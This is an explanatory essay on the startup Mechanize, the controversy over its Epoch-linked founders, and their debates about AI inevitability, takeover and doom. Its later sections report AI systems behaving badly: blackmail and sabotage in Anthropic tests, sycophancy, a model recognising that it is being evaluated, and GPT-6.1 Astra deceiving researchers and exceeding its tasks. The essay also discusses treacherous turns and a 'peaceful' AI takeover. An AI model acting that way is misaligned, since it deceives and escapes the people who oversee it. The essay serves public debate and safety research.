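On X, Barnett described the company as a bet that AI's main value would come from broad automation rather than from "geniuses in a data center". The phrase alludes to a view popular among the heads of AI companies that AI will transform the world mainly by doing science.

Erdil and Barnett had argued against that picture in a spring 2025 essay for Epoch, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They thought that research and development accounts for less of economic growth than people suppose. They also thought that researchers do much besides abstract reasoning, such as running experiments and working with other people, and that an AI able to do all of it could do most other jobs too. They therefore expected AI to automate a large part of ordinary work before it fully automated science.

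A simple model from growth economics shows why automating labour matters so much. Let output depend on capital K and labour L as

output = K^0.4 × L^0.6

so that capital earns 40% of income and labour 60%. If a country doubles its machines but has the same number of workers, output rises by a factor of 2^0.4, or about 32%. The extra machines have too few people to run them. If AI can do the work, investment can double the labour as well as the machines, and output doubles. The larger output then pays for the next doubling, and no new invention is required. In reality land, energy and raw materials would slow this down, as would any jobs that people insist on giving to other people.

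The founders agreed more about where the value would come from than about when it would arrive. Barnett expected the transformation sooner than Erdil did, and the two had debated their timelines on an Epoch podcast. When Besiroglu and Erdil appeared on Patel's podcast around the launch, they put AGI decades away, and one of them said 30 to 40 years. Someone with that forecast can think there is plenty of time to make AI safe and much to gain by hurrying. Many of the people the founders upset expected AGI within a few years.

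One EA Forum critic doubted that anybody could automate the whole economy without also speeding up the race to build superhuman AI researchers. Mechanize's later work supports this objection. The company started with software engineering, a large part of AI development, and built its tools for frontier models. Erdil and Barnett may still be right that most of the eventual value lies in ordinary jobs, but the company's first effect, if it has one, is on AI development.

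Another critic argued that full automation would undermine Barnett's case for peace through trade between humans and AIs. Once human labour is worthless, the critic said, humans would have no work to offer but would still have land and capital that AIs could take. The critic said this is more or less why people don't trade with most other species. Humans could still trade as owners, but only as long as AIs respected their ownership.

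### What Epoch was for

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, called Barnett a "sellout and traitor" on X. Whether he had anything to betray depends partly on what kind of organization Epoch was.

Many people took Epoch for an AI safety organisation. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, paid for much of Epoch's research. Epoch appealed for donations on the EA Forum in early 2023, hoping to cover its costs until September 2025, and was still advertising jobs there in December 2024. A commenter who reread those posts found no specific claim that Epoch belonged to the AI safety community, though he thought readers could reasonably have assumed some sympathy with it.

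After the launch, Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, said he had helped start Epoch to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. On balance he now supported faster development. He was not very concerned about a violent takeover, but he did worry about concentrated power and about humans gradually losing control. He also gave a personal version of Barnett's argument about the harm of delay, saying that for some of his older relatives it might matter a lot whether AI brought explosive growth in 10 years or in 20.

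Sevilla also said that these were his own views, that Epoch's staff disagreed among themselves, and that forecasters far more alarmed than him relied heavily on Epoch's work. He stayed at Epoch when the others left. Epoch reposted the Mechanize announcement and wished the founders luck, which some readers took as tacit approval.

His account raised the possibility that, if Epoch's leaders had grown less worried about AI risk since 2023, the organisation might have been spending money that donors gave when those leaders held different views. One commenter suggested that an organisation in this position may have to offer to return unspent money, as a progressive campaign group should if it turned moderate. Another asked whether 80,000 Hours, an EA careers charity, would then owe refunds for its decision to concentrate on AI. The first commenter conceded that the case for refunds was weaker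 for Epoch than for the campaign group, because Epoch's donors had arguably received the forecasts they paid for.

Nobody in the forum argument quoted the terms of a grant or any statement by a funder about the spin-off. Michael Dickens, one of Barnett's critics, first wrote that the money had come from people who wanted to slow AI down. Chris Leong, another critic, corrected him, saying he believed the funders wanted to understand trends in AI without accidentally speeding it up. Dickens accepted the correction and changed his comment. Leong's description would make Mechanize an outcome the funders had hoped to avoid, which is less serious than a broken agreement.

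### Did Barnett misuse Epoch's money or results?

Dickens accused Barnett of accepting money meant for AI safety and using what it had produced to do the opposite. Barnett denied this, saying he had never diverted funds earmarked for slowing AI. He said Mechanize was a new, independent company and was not funded by the donations that had supported his earlier work. He also wrote that the founders "do not plan on meaningfully making use of" benchmarks, datasets or tools from their previous jobs.

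Leong called this a useful clarification but thought that "meaningfully" left Barnett a lot of room, and he could not tell exactly what Barnett had denied. Barnett replied that he had clearly answered an accusation made without evidence, and that his critics were still treating the accusation as credible. Leong said that many effective altruists had been too quick to believe OpenAI and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and EA donor later convicted of fraud, and that he did not want to repeat the mistake.

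Leong was right about the wording, since a promise not to make meaningful use of something allows some use of it. But the accusers had to show that Mechanize was using Epoch's material, and they didn't. Before the exchange, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had only wondered whether Mechanize would have to pay Epoch for its benchmarks. Dickens ended up with a narrower complaint, that Barnett's knowledge of AI trends had presumably helped him see that a company like this could make money. That is very likely true, but it is also true of anyone who read Epoch's published research and invested accordingly. Dickens wasn't sure that Barnett had behaved badly, and thought that if anyone had, it was Besiroglu, who had co-founded Epoch.

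### Duties to funders and damage to trust

Barnett said it would be absurd if everyone who had worked for a charity had to follow its funders' opinions forever. A commenter argued that a duty lasting only a few years would be enough to condemn the founders, and that society often expects people not to go straight from taking one side's resources to working for the other. The commenter would probably have cleared Barnett of betrayal, but didn't want anyone to conclude from this that no such duty exists.

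Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had asked around privately. As far as he could tell, the founders had gained nothing improper from Epoch's funders, only things like skills and reputation. He saw the arrangement as a fair exchange between people whose values partly overlapped. A lawyer who changes sides takes along a client's secrets, but Epoch existed to publish its findings. It also had no official position for the founders to abandon, if Sevilla's description of its staff is accurate.

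Leong's main objection still stands, because it doesn't depend on Barnett having broken a promise. Leong thought that forecasting organisations should employ people who disagree with one another, and that funders would now hesitate to pay for this because any sceptic they supported might learn the field at their expense and then leave to build the technology they feared. He called the company "a major burning of the commons" and was comfortable describing it as a betrayal "of sorts".

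If funders react by supporting only researchers who share their fears, they will get worse forecasts and penalise sceptics who never founded anything. Some forum members concluded that safety organisations should hire people who share their values. One replied that funders should just find out what an organisation's leaders think before funding it. Funders could have learned Barnett's views by reading his posts.

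The accusation may also have damaged trust. Barnett had argued with his opponents in public for years, and another sceptic who saw him accused of betrayal might say less. Barnett similarly wrote that a community that excuses baseless attacks makes honest discussion harder.

### Was he a traitor to his principles?

Erich Grunewald checked the insults "sell-out" and "traitor" against their dictionary definitions. A sell-out betrays his own principles for expedience, but Barnett thought Mechanize was good for the world, or at least not bad. A traitor is gravely disloyal. Barnett still endorsed the principles of effective altruism, and he could hardly be disloyal to the AI safety cause when he had never really accepted it. Grunewald was less certain about loyalty to the community, since many people had thought of Epoch's staff as fellow members, but it still seemed wrong to him to call someone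 a traitor for reaching an unorthodox conclusion about the facts.

Another commenter argued that Barnett could be a traitor only if he had once presented himself as a supporter of slowing AI, and that he had instead argued publicly and at length against doing so for at least two and a half years. The dates support this. Barnett asked effective altruists to consider the case for acceleration in February 2024, more than a year before he had a company to promote. The business is therefore unlikely to have produced his opinion, though owning a stake in it may make the opinion harder to give up.

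Barnett called the dispute a "measured, academic disagreement", but his critics had the stronger argument on this point because he had founded a company. One critic observed that we lock up murderers even though we let philosophers argue that existence is bad. Barnett's openness about his views clears him of deceit, but an effective altruist who thinks faster AI may kill everyone has the same reason to oppose Mechanize whether or not its founders are sincere.

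Another reason for the reaction, Barnett believed, was that slowing AI had become a "sacred" value that united much of the community more strongly than its other values did, although it depended on uncertain empirical assumptions. He compared some of the behaviour to a cult's. One critic called the comparison lazy because anyone in a dispute with a group can make it. Barnett later explained that he was referring to how people handled the accusation, not to Leong's request for clarification. He conceded that "cult-like" had probably produced "more heat than light" and said he would be more careful with such language.

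The replies don't fit very well with the picture of a community defending something sacred. Nanda called Elmore's post unreasonable and said he had no issue with Barnett calling himself an effective altruist. Several people objected to Barnett's description of Elmore as a prominent member of the movement. She had organised its Harvard group and written one of the forum's best-known posts, but many members now regarded her style of campaigning as fringe. One defender of the company disclosed an investment in it. There was also plenty of hostility, mostly about how the company might affect AI timelines.

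### The Google deal

Mechanize raised $9.1 million in April 2026, at a valuation of $500 million. In August *Business Insider* reported that Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. Mechanize had 35 staff, according to Dina (2026) in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, so the deal would be worth over $40 million per employee. Google wanted its AI to write better code. According to 凤凰网, under the plan being discussed, Mechanize would remain a company and keep its technology, while Google would get a non-exclusive licence and hire some of the staff to evaluate and develop models. Both companies declined to comment.

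By 12 September Google had completed the hiring. 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina that relays *Business Insider*, reports that Besiroglu joined Google DeepMind in August, as did more than ten Mechanize engineers. Guive Assadi became chief executive of Mechanize, which was expected to continue its other business. Such deals give the buyer people and technology without the antitrust review that a full merger can bring. The final price is unclear. The article describes the financial terms as public, but the only figure it gives is the $1.5 billion from the earlier talks.

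In October DeepMind was recruiting for a new team called Polaris, which will build evaluations for AI coding agents. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'No Degree Needed'* that Besiroglu put total pay at $550,000 to $1.1 million.

None of the reports says whether Barnett joined Google, stayed at Mechanize or went elsewhere, or what he received from the deal. 新浪网 refers to Mechanize losing its founding team, which suggests that he and Erdil left too, but it names only Besiroglu among those who moved to Google.

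## The founders' essays on inevitability and doom, and the replies

In the autumn of 2025, when Mechanize was half a year old, its three founders published two essays defending their work. In the first, they argued that full automation will come whatever anyone does and that people should speed it up. In the second, they argued that the best-known argument that AI will kill everyone has almost no evidence to support it.

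### Is the path of technology fixed?

In *The future of AI is already written*, posted on 6 October, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) say that AI companies face a false choice between building tools that help people work and building agents that replace them. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can slow the water with barriers, but it will still reach the valley floor.

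Their main evidence is that inventors working apart keep inventing the same things. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. A British and a German engineer ran the first jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The founders argue that whole societies converge too, since the Aztecs had irrigation, currency, tax officials and a professional army before they met the Spanish. They see the same pattern in AI, because by their estimate enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

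Some societies appear to have turned down technologies such as nuclear power and human cloning. The founders answer that nuclear power is easy to restrict because coal and gas do nearly the same job for nearly the same price. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. The founders admit that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but they note that it would take decades to give anyone an advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation. They conclude that nobody can permanently prevent a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages. They argue that full automation offers such advantages because the number of human workers no longer limits output. A person with a vacuum cleaner cleans one room at a time, whereas a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

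*Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025) takes its name from John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born. Luke Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to keep people in work, so he has a commercial interest too. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys, and the Maya built an almost straight road more than sixty miles long, but neither had carts. Governments paid for solar and wind power for years before either could compete with fossil fuels. Drago also objects that the founders' theory can't be disproved, because whenever a society neglects a technology, they can say the technology must not have offered a decisive advantage.

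These examples refute the essay's broadest claims by showing that the order and timing of inventions can vary a great deal. They don't refute its narrower claim about quick and overwhelming advantages, because in none of them did rival powers all give up such an advantage. Nuclear weapons are the closest test, with mixed results. Only nine countries have them, stockpiles have shrunk since the Cold War, and nobody has used one in war since 1945, but nobody has managed to abolish them.

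Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who co-wrote the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that the founders ignored the possibility that humanity will get better at making choices. Civilisation is badly coordinated today, he wrote, but it is becoming more deliberate, and a deliberate civilisation could choose its path through the possible technologies. He saw a race between people building tools for coordination and people making human labour worthless. A LessWrong commenter replied that such a civilisation might take 100 to 500 years to emerge, while AI is a problem for the next 10 to 50. That gap is a good reason not to count on Kulveit's hope, though a treaty on one technology needs far less coordination than he had in mind.

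The essay is also hard to reconcile with Barnett's case against a pause, which rested partly on the worry that a stable world regime might never allow AI to be built. If full automation is inevitable, that worry was misplaced. He may have changed his mind, or he may have signed a stronger statement than he would have made alone.

### From inevitable to worth hurrying

The founders concede that people can delay a technology. They have to, because Mechanize could not speed anything up if the timing were fixed. But if people can choose the timing, inevitability is no reason to hurry. One commenter observed that a car going 60 miles an hour will certainly stop, but its passengers still care whether it stops by braking or by hitting a wall.

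*Water Above the Ocean* makes this argument while accepting that technology largely determines what societies are like. Its author compares AI to the end of the British Empire, which was coming in any case. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, but in India the process displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands. Faster AI gives society less time to prepare and adapt. The author accepts that delay also kills people and thinks acceleration might be worth the risk, but says the founders should argue for it properly instead of pretending they have no choice.

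The founders make their positive case in the last few paragraphs of the essay. They expect great material abundance, medical cures that could extend billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. This repeats Barnett's earlier argument about the harm of delay but omits the risks. Elsewhere he had weighed lives saved against the chance of extinction. The case for acceleration has to rest on that comparison, because inevitability can't justify it.

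Inevitability might still excuse a company for joining in, because somebody else would do the same work, but it would also mean that the company does little good. If a rival would have built the same thing three months later, Mechanize brings the cures forward by three months and leaves people three months less to prepare.

The founders' argument about cloning has a similar weakness. They say that one generation of restraint is weak evidence that humanity can resist a technology forever. A commenter replied that delaying superintelligence by a generation might be very useful. Most people who want an AI pause would be very happy with one that lasted thirty years.

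### Violent and peaceful disempowerment

Kulveit called the essay an example of how clever people doing something evil find clever reasons to think themselves heroes. Another LessWrong user answered that the founders had held similar views well before they started the company. Kulveit then quoted Barnett's doom scenario of May 2023, in which AIs' values drift after people hand them power. Barnett had called this "very bad". Kulveit said that by 2025 Barnett was treating much the same future as inevitable and good, and trying to bring it about sooner. In 2023 Barnett had also thought that people might avoid the outcome by asking AIs to foresee it, but the 2025 essay does not mention this possibility.

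Barnett replied that his views had changed on a variety of factual and moral questions, but less than Kulveit inferred from one comment. He still largely agreed with that comment, and the scenario was still his best guess at how things could go wrong. He said his mistake had been failing to distinguish violent disempowerment, in which AIs take power by force, from peaceful disempowerment, in which humans willingly transfer power through legal and economic processes. He considered the violent kind morally bad and thought the peaceful kind would probably be good or at least neutral. He quoted another of his comments from 2023, in which he had said that a peaceful AI takeover "would be good, IMO".

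He hoped his work would bring about a peaceful takeover. He thought a violent one was possible but unlikely, and that pausing AI would not make it meaningfully less likely. Even if a pause did help, he considered the risk low enough to accept for the billions of lives that faster AI could save.

The second quotation is good evidence that Barnett did not invent the distinction to defend Mechanize. But it doesn't separate the two futures as much as he needs it to. In his own scenario the peaceful transfer comes first, and it leaves people unable to do anything when the AIs stop listening. Someone who hastens the transfer also hastens the moment when human safety depends on the AIs' values not changing. Barnett would have to answer that the drift is unlikely, or that AIs with legal rights would have reasons to remain peaceful, as he had argued in 2024. Kulveit was also right that Barnett's attitude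 had changed. In 2023 Barnett didn't know what to do about this scenario, and two years later he was confident enough to speed up the automation that begins it.

### Losing a livelihood lawfully

Peaceful transfers can still hurt people. A commenter asked Barnett about a case where AIs break no laws but buy up farmland and use it for something else, until large numbers of humans can't provide for themselves. Barnett said that it would be bad if a large fraction of humans became destitute and died, whether AIs or other humans caused it. He didn't expect this to happen if AIs received legal rights, because automation would create so much wealth that meeting everyone's material needs would be very easy. He listed the ways people could get an income without competing against machines:

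- government welfare
- charity and help from family members
- interest, dividends and the sale of assets
- jobs where customers prefer a human, perhaps including childcare

The commenter expected the number of jobs of the last kind to be negligible compared with the number of people who need work. They also thought it reckless to let more than 90% of humanity depend on welfare or charity, because people lose their bargaining power when they are no longer needed as workers.

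Drago quotes an article from earlier in 2025 in which Barnett put the chance that human wages would fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. In another Mechanize post, the founders answered this concern by arguing that governments already redistribute income on a huge scale, even though the rich would rather they didn't. Drago replied that governments have so far needed their citizens' work and taxes. In states funded by oil instead, rulers have often kept the money, although Qatar, which the founders cite, shares it widely.

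Another commenter thought that military power mattered more than wages. The commenter argued that rulers have always needed ordinary people's labour but mostly treated them badly until firearms made mass armies worth having, and that AI weapons would make those armies unnecessary again. Kulveit answered that one form of power can usually be converted into another, and that modern armies could already crush much larger revolts than they do, but economic dependence and culture hold them back.

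Barnett is probably right that supporting everybody would be affordable. If output rose tenfold and the population stayed the same, a tenth of it would give every person today's average income. But whoever controls the output may not agree to pay, and some things people need may remain scarce. In Barnett's article on wages, wages fall in the long run partly because land and energy stay scarce. That scarcity would also make food more expensive for anyone on a fixed income, as in the farmland example.

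### The attack on the case for doom

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu replied on 25 November in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that the book relies on parables and makes no predictions that can be tested on present systems. They called its methods closer to theology than to science.

The book compares training an AI to evolution. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for having surviving offspring, but produced people who like ice cream and use contraception. Training might likewise produce an AI that wants something its developers never intended. The founders answer that evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life. AI developers instead use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the numbers in a neural network to improve its score. The founders think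 this is more like a human brain learning. They argue that a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too, and conclude that "you do get what you train for".

A commenter on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* replied that developers choose a scoring rule and a method of updating those numbers, not each number individually, and that instructions that simple would fit easily into DNA. A LessWrong user raised the more basic objection that many different sets of values would produce the same good behaviour in training, and that adjusting every number in the network does nothing to tell them apart. S.K., who posted a line-by-line rebuttal on LessWrong, noted that societies have also taught people to condemn extramarital sex, with much less success. The founders are right that the comparison with evolution is weak evidence for doom, but their own comparison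 with upbringing is not much stronger as evidence for safety.

They then turn to the book's evidence that AIs already have "alien drives". Yudkowsky and Soares list cases such as Claude Opus 4 blackmailing people in tests, ChatGPT flattering users after an update, and Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, calling itself "MechaHitler". The founders reply that this behaviour is recognisably human and rare, and that millions of people use AIs every day without catching one plotting to kill everyone. They argue that suspecting the AIs anyway is like suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office has poisoned them.

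S.K. gave the stranger example of GPT-4o, which fixated on spirals and urged users to post about them on Reddit. He or she also pointed out that Grok's outburst apparently followed an ordinary instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and that almost no human would respond to that instruction by playing Hitler. But whether a drive is alien matters less than both sides suggest, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too, as one EA Forum commenter said. The lack of takeover plots is also weak evidence, since no AI in 2025 could have taken over the world, and an AI that understood this would have had no reason to try.

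The book's third claim is that humanity gets only one try. Engineers can test an AI while it is too weak to kill everyone, but their methods must then work the first time on one that is strong enough. The founders see no sharp line between these two stages. Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world, and the founders expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range, where people can notice problems and correct them. OpenAI made its models far more obedient in this way from GPT-1 to GPT-5.

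The best reply to the founders is that even if AI improves slowly through a middle range of capability, there will eventually be a first system that could disempower humanity if it tried. Lessons from weaker systems help only if the stronger one fails in similar ways, and an AI planning a treacherous turn would pass every round of testing. Iteration fixes faults that people can see and survive. Although the founders have shown that developers will have many chances to learn, they haven't shown that developers will learn about this fault.

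### Can one book stand for the whole case?

The founders admit that no single text unites the AI safety community, and chose Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the closest thing to one. A reader named Tristan said they should have answered the best version of the argument instead. In the version he knew from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an AI's goals need only differ from what humanity collectively wants, whether or not they are alien. Yarrow Bouchard, who had encouraged another member to share the essay on the EA Forum, replied that this was a separate argument that Yudkowsky and Soares would not accept as theirs. She agreed that refuting them does not refute everyone else. A defender of the book said it was a short introduction for the public, and that non-experts who finished it as pessimistic as its authors were making a mistake.

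People can also accept the founders' best evidence and still worry about AI risk. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which its author first wrote for colleagues at Anthropic, grants that most current language models are "pretty well aligned". Barnett's own doom scenario doesn't depend on alien drives or deception, so *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* gives no reason to think it less likely.

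Some readers distrusted the essay because its authors profit from acceleration. Barnett agreed that this suspicion was more plausible about him than about Yudkowsky, because he stood to make far more money, but noted that he had publicly argued for his main views before the company existed. Someone replied that motivated reasoning is mostly self-deception, which being open about one's views can't rule out. That is true, but it applies to anyone with a stake in the debate, and it doesn't show which of the essay's arguments are wrong.

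### How well alignment generalised in 2026

The main disagreement in most of these exchanges is whether good behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and measured how often it took these actions after different kinds of extra training.

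| Extra training | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | about 3% |
| A larger set of those examples (85 million tokens, or pieces of text) | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas of their own (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

The last row is the best evidence for Barnett. The model learned from giving advice in conversation, and then behaved better when it acted for itself. This training needed about a twenty-eighth as much text as training on near-copies of the test, and the model also did better on a broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

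The same research also shows alignment generalising badly. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 misbehaved because nearly all its safety training was ordinary chat, which didn't carry over to situations where it could use tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost stopped blackmailing people but still misbehaved far more often than later models in very different situations. In the experiments, too, training on near-copies of the test reduced misconduct on the test but not on separate audits. So developers can get the behaviour they train for and find it narrower than they wanted, which counts against the founders' claim that training and behaviour are closely and predictably linked. The experiments used older models in invented scenarios, and don't show how a much more capable system would behave.

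*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows that two models given identical alignment training can still end up with different values if they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave. This supports the objection that many sets of values fit the same training. It also gives Barnett a partial answer, because developers can choose the earlier documents too.

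Good test scores can also mislead. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misalignment, but that researchers found it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Their discovery counts in favour of iteration, but a low score alone no longer shows that a model is safe.

OpenAI provided the most public case. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that in internal tests the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (relayed in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels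 GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

Barnett can fairly call this iterative development. OpenAI found the problem before release, gave up a valuable product, and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Yet the founders had cited OpenAI's progress up to GPT-5 as proof that this method makes AI safer, and less than a year later the company had a more capable model that was too deceptive to sell. The testers caught the withheld model, so it was not the patient schemer of the treacherous turn, and its failure doesn't show whether they would catch a model that was better at hiding.
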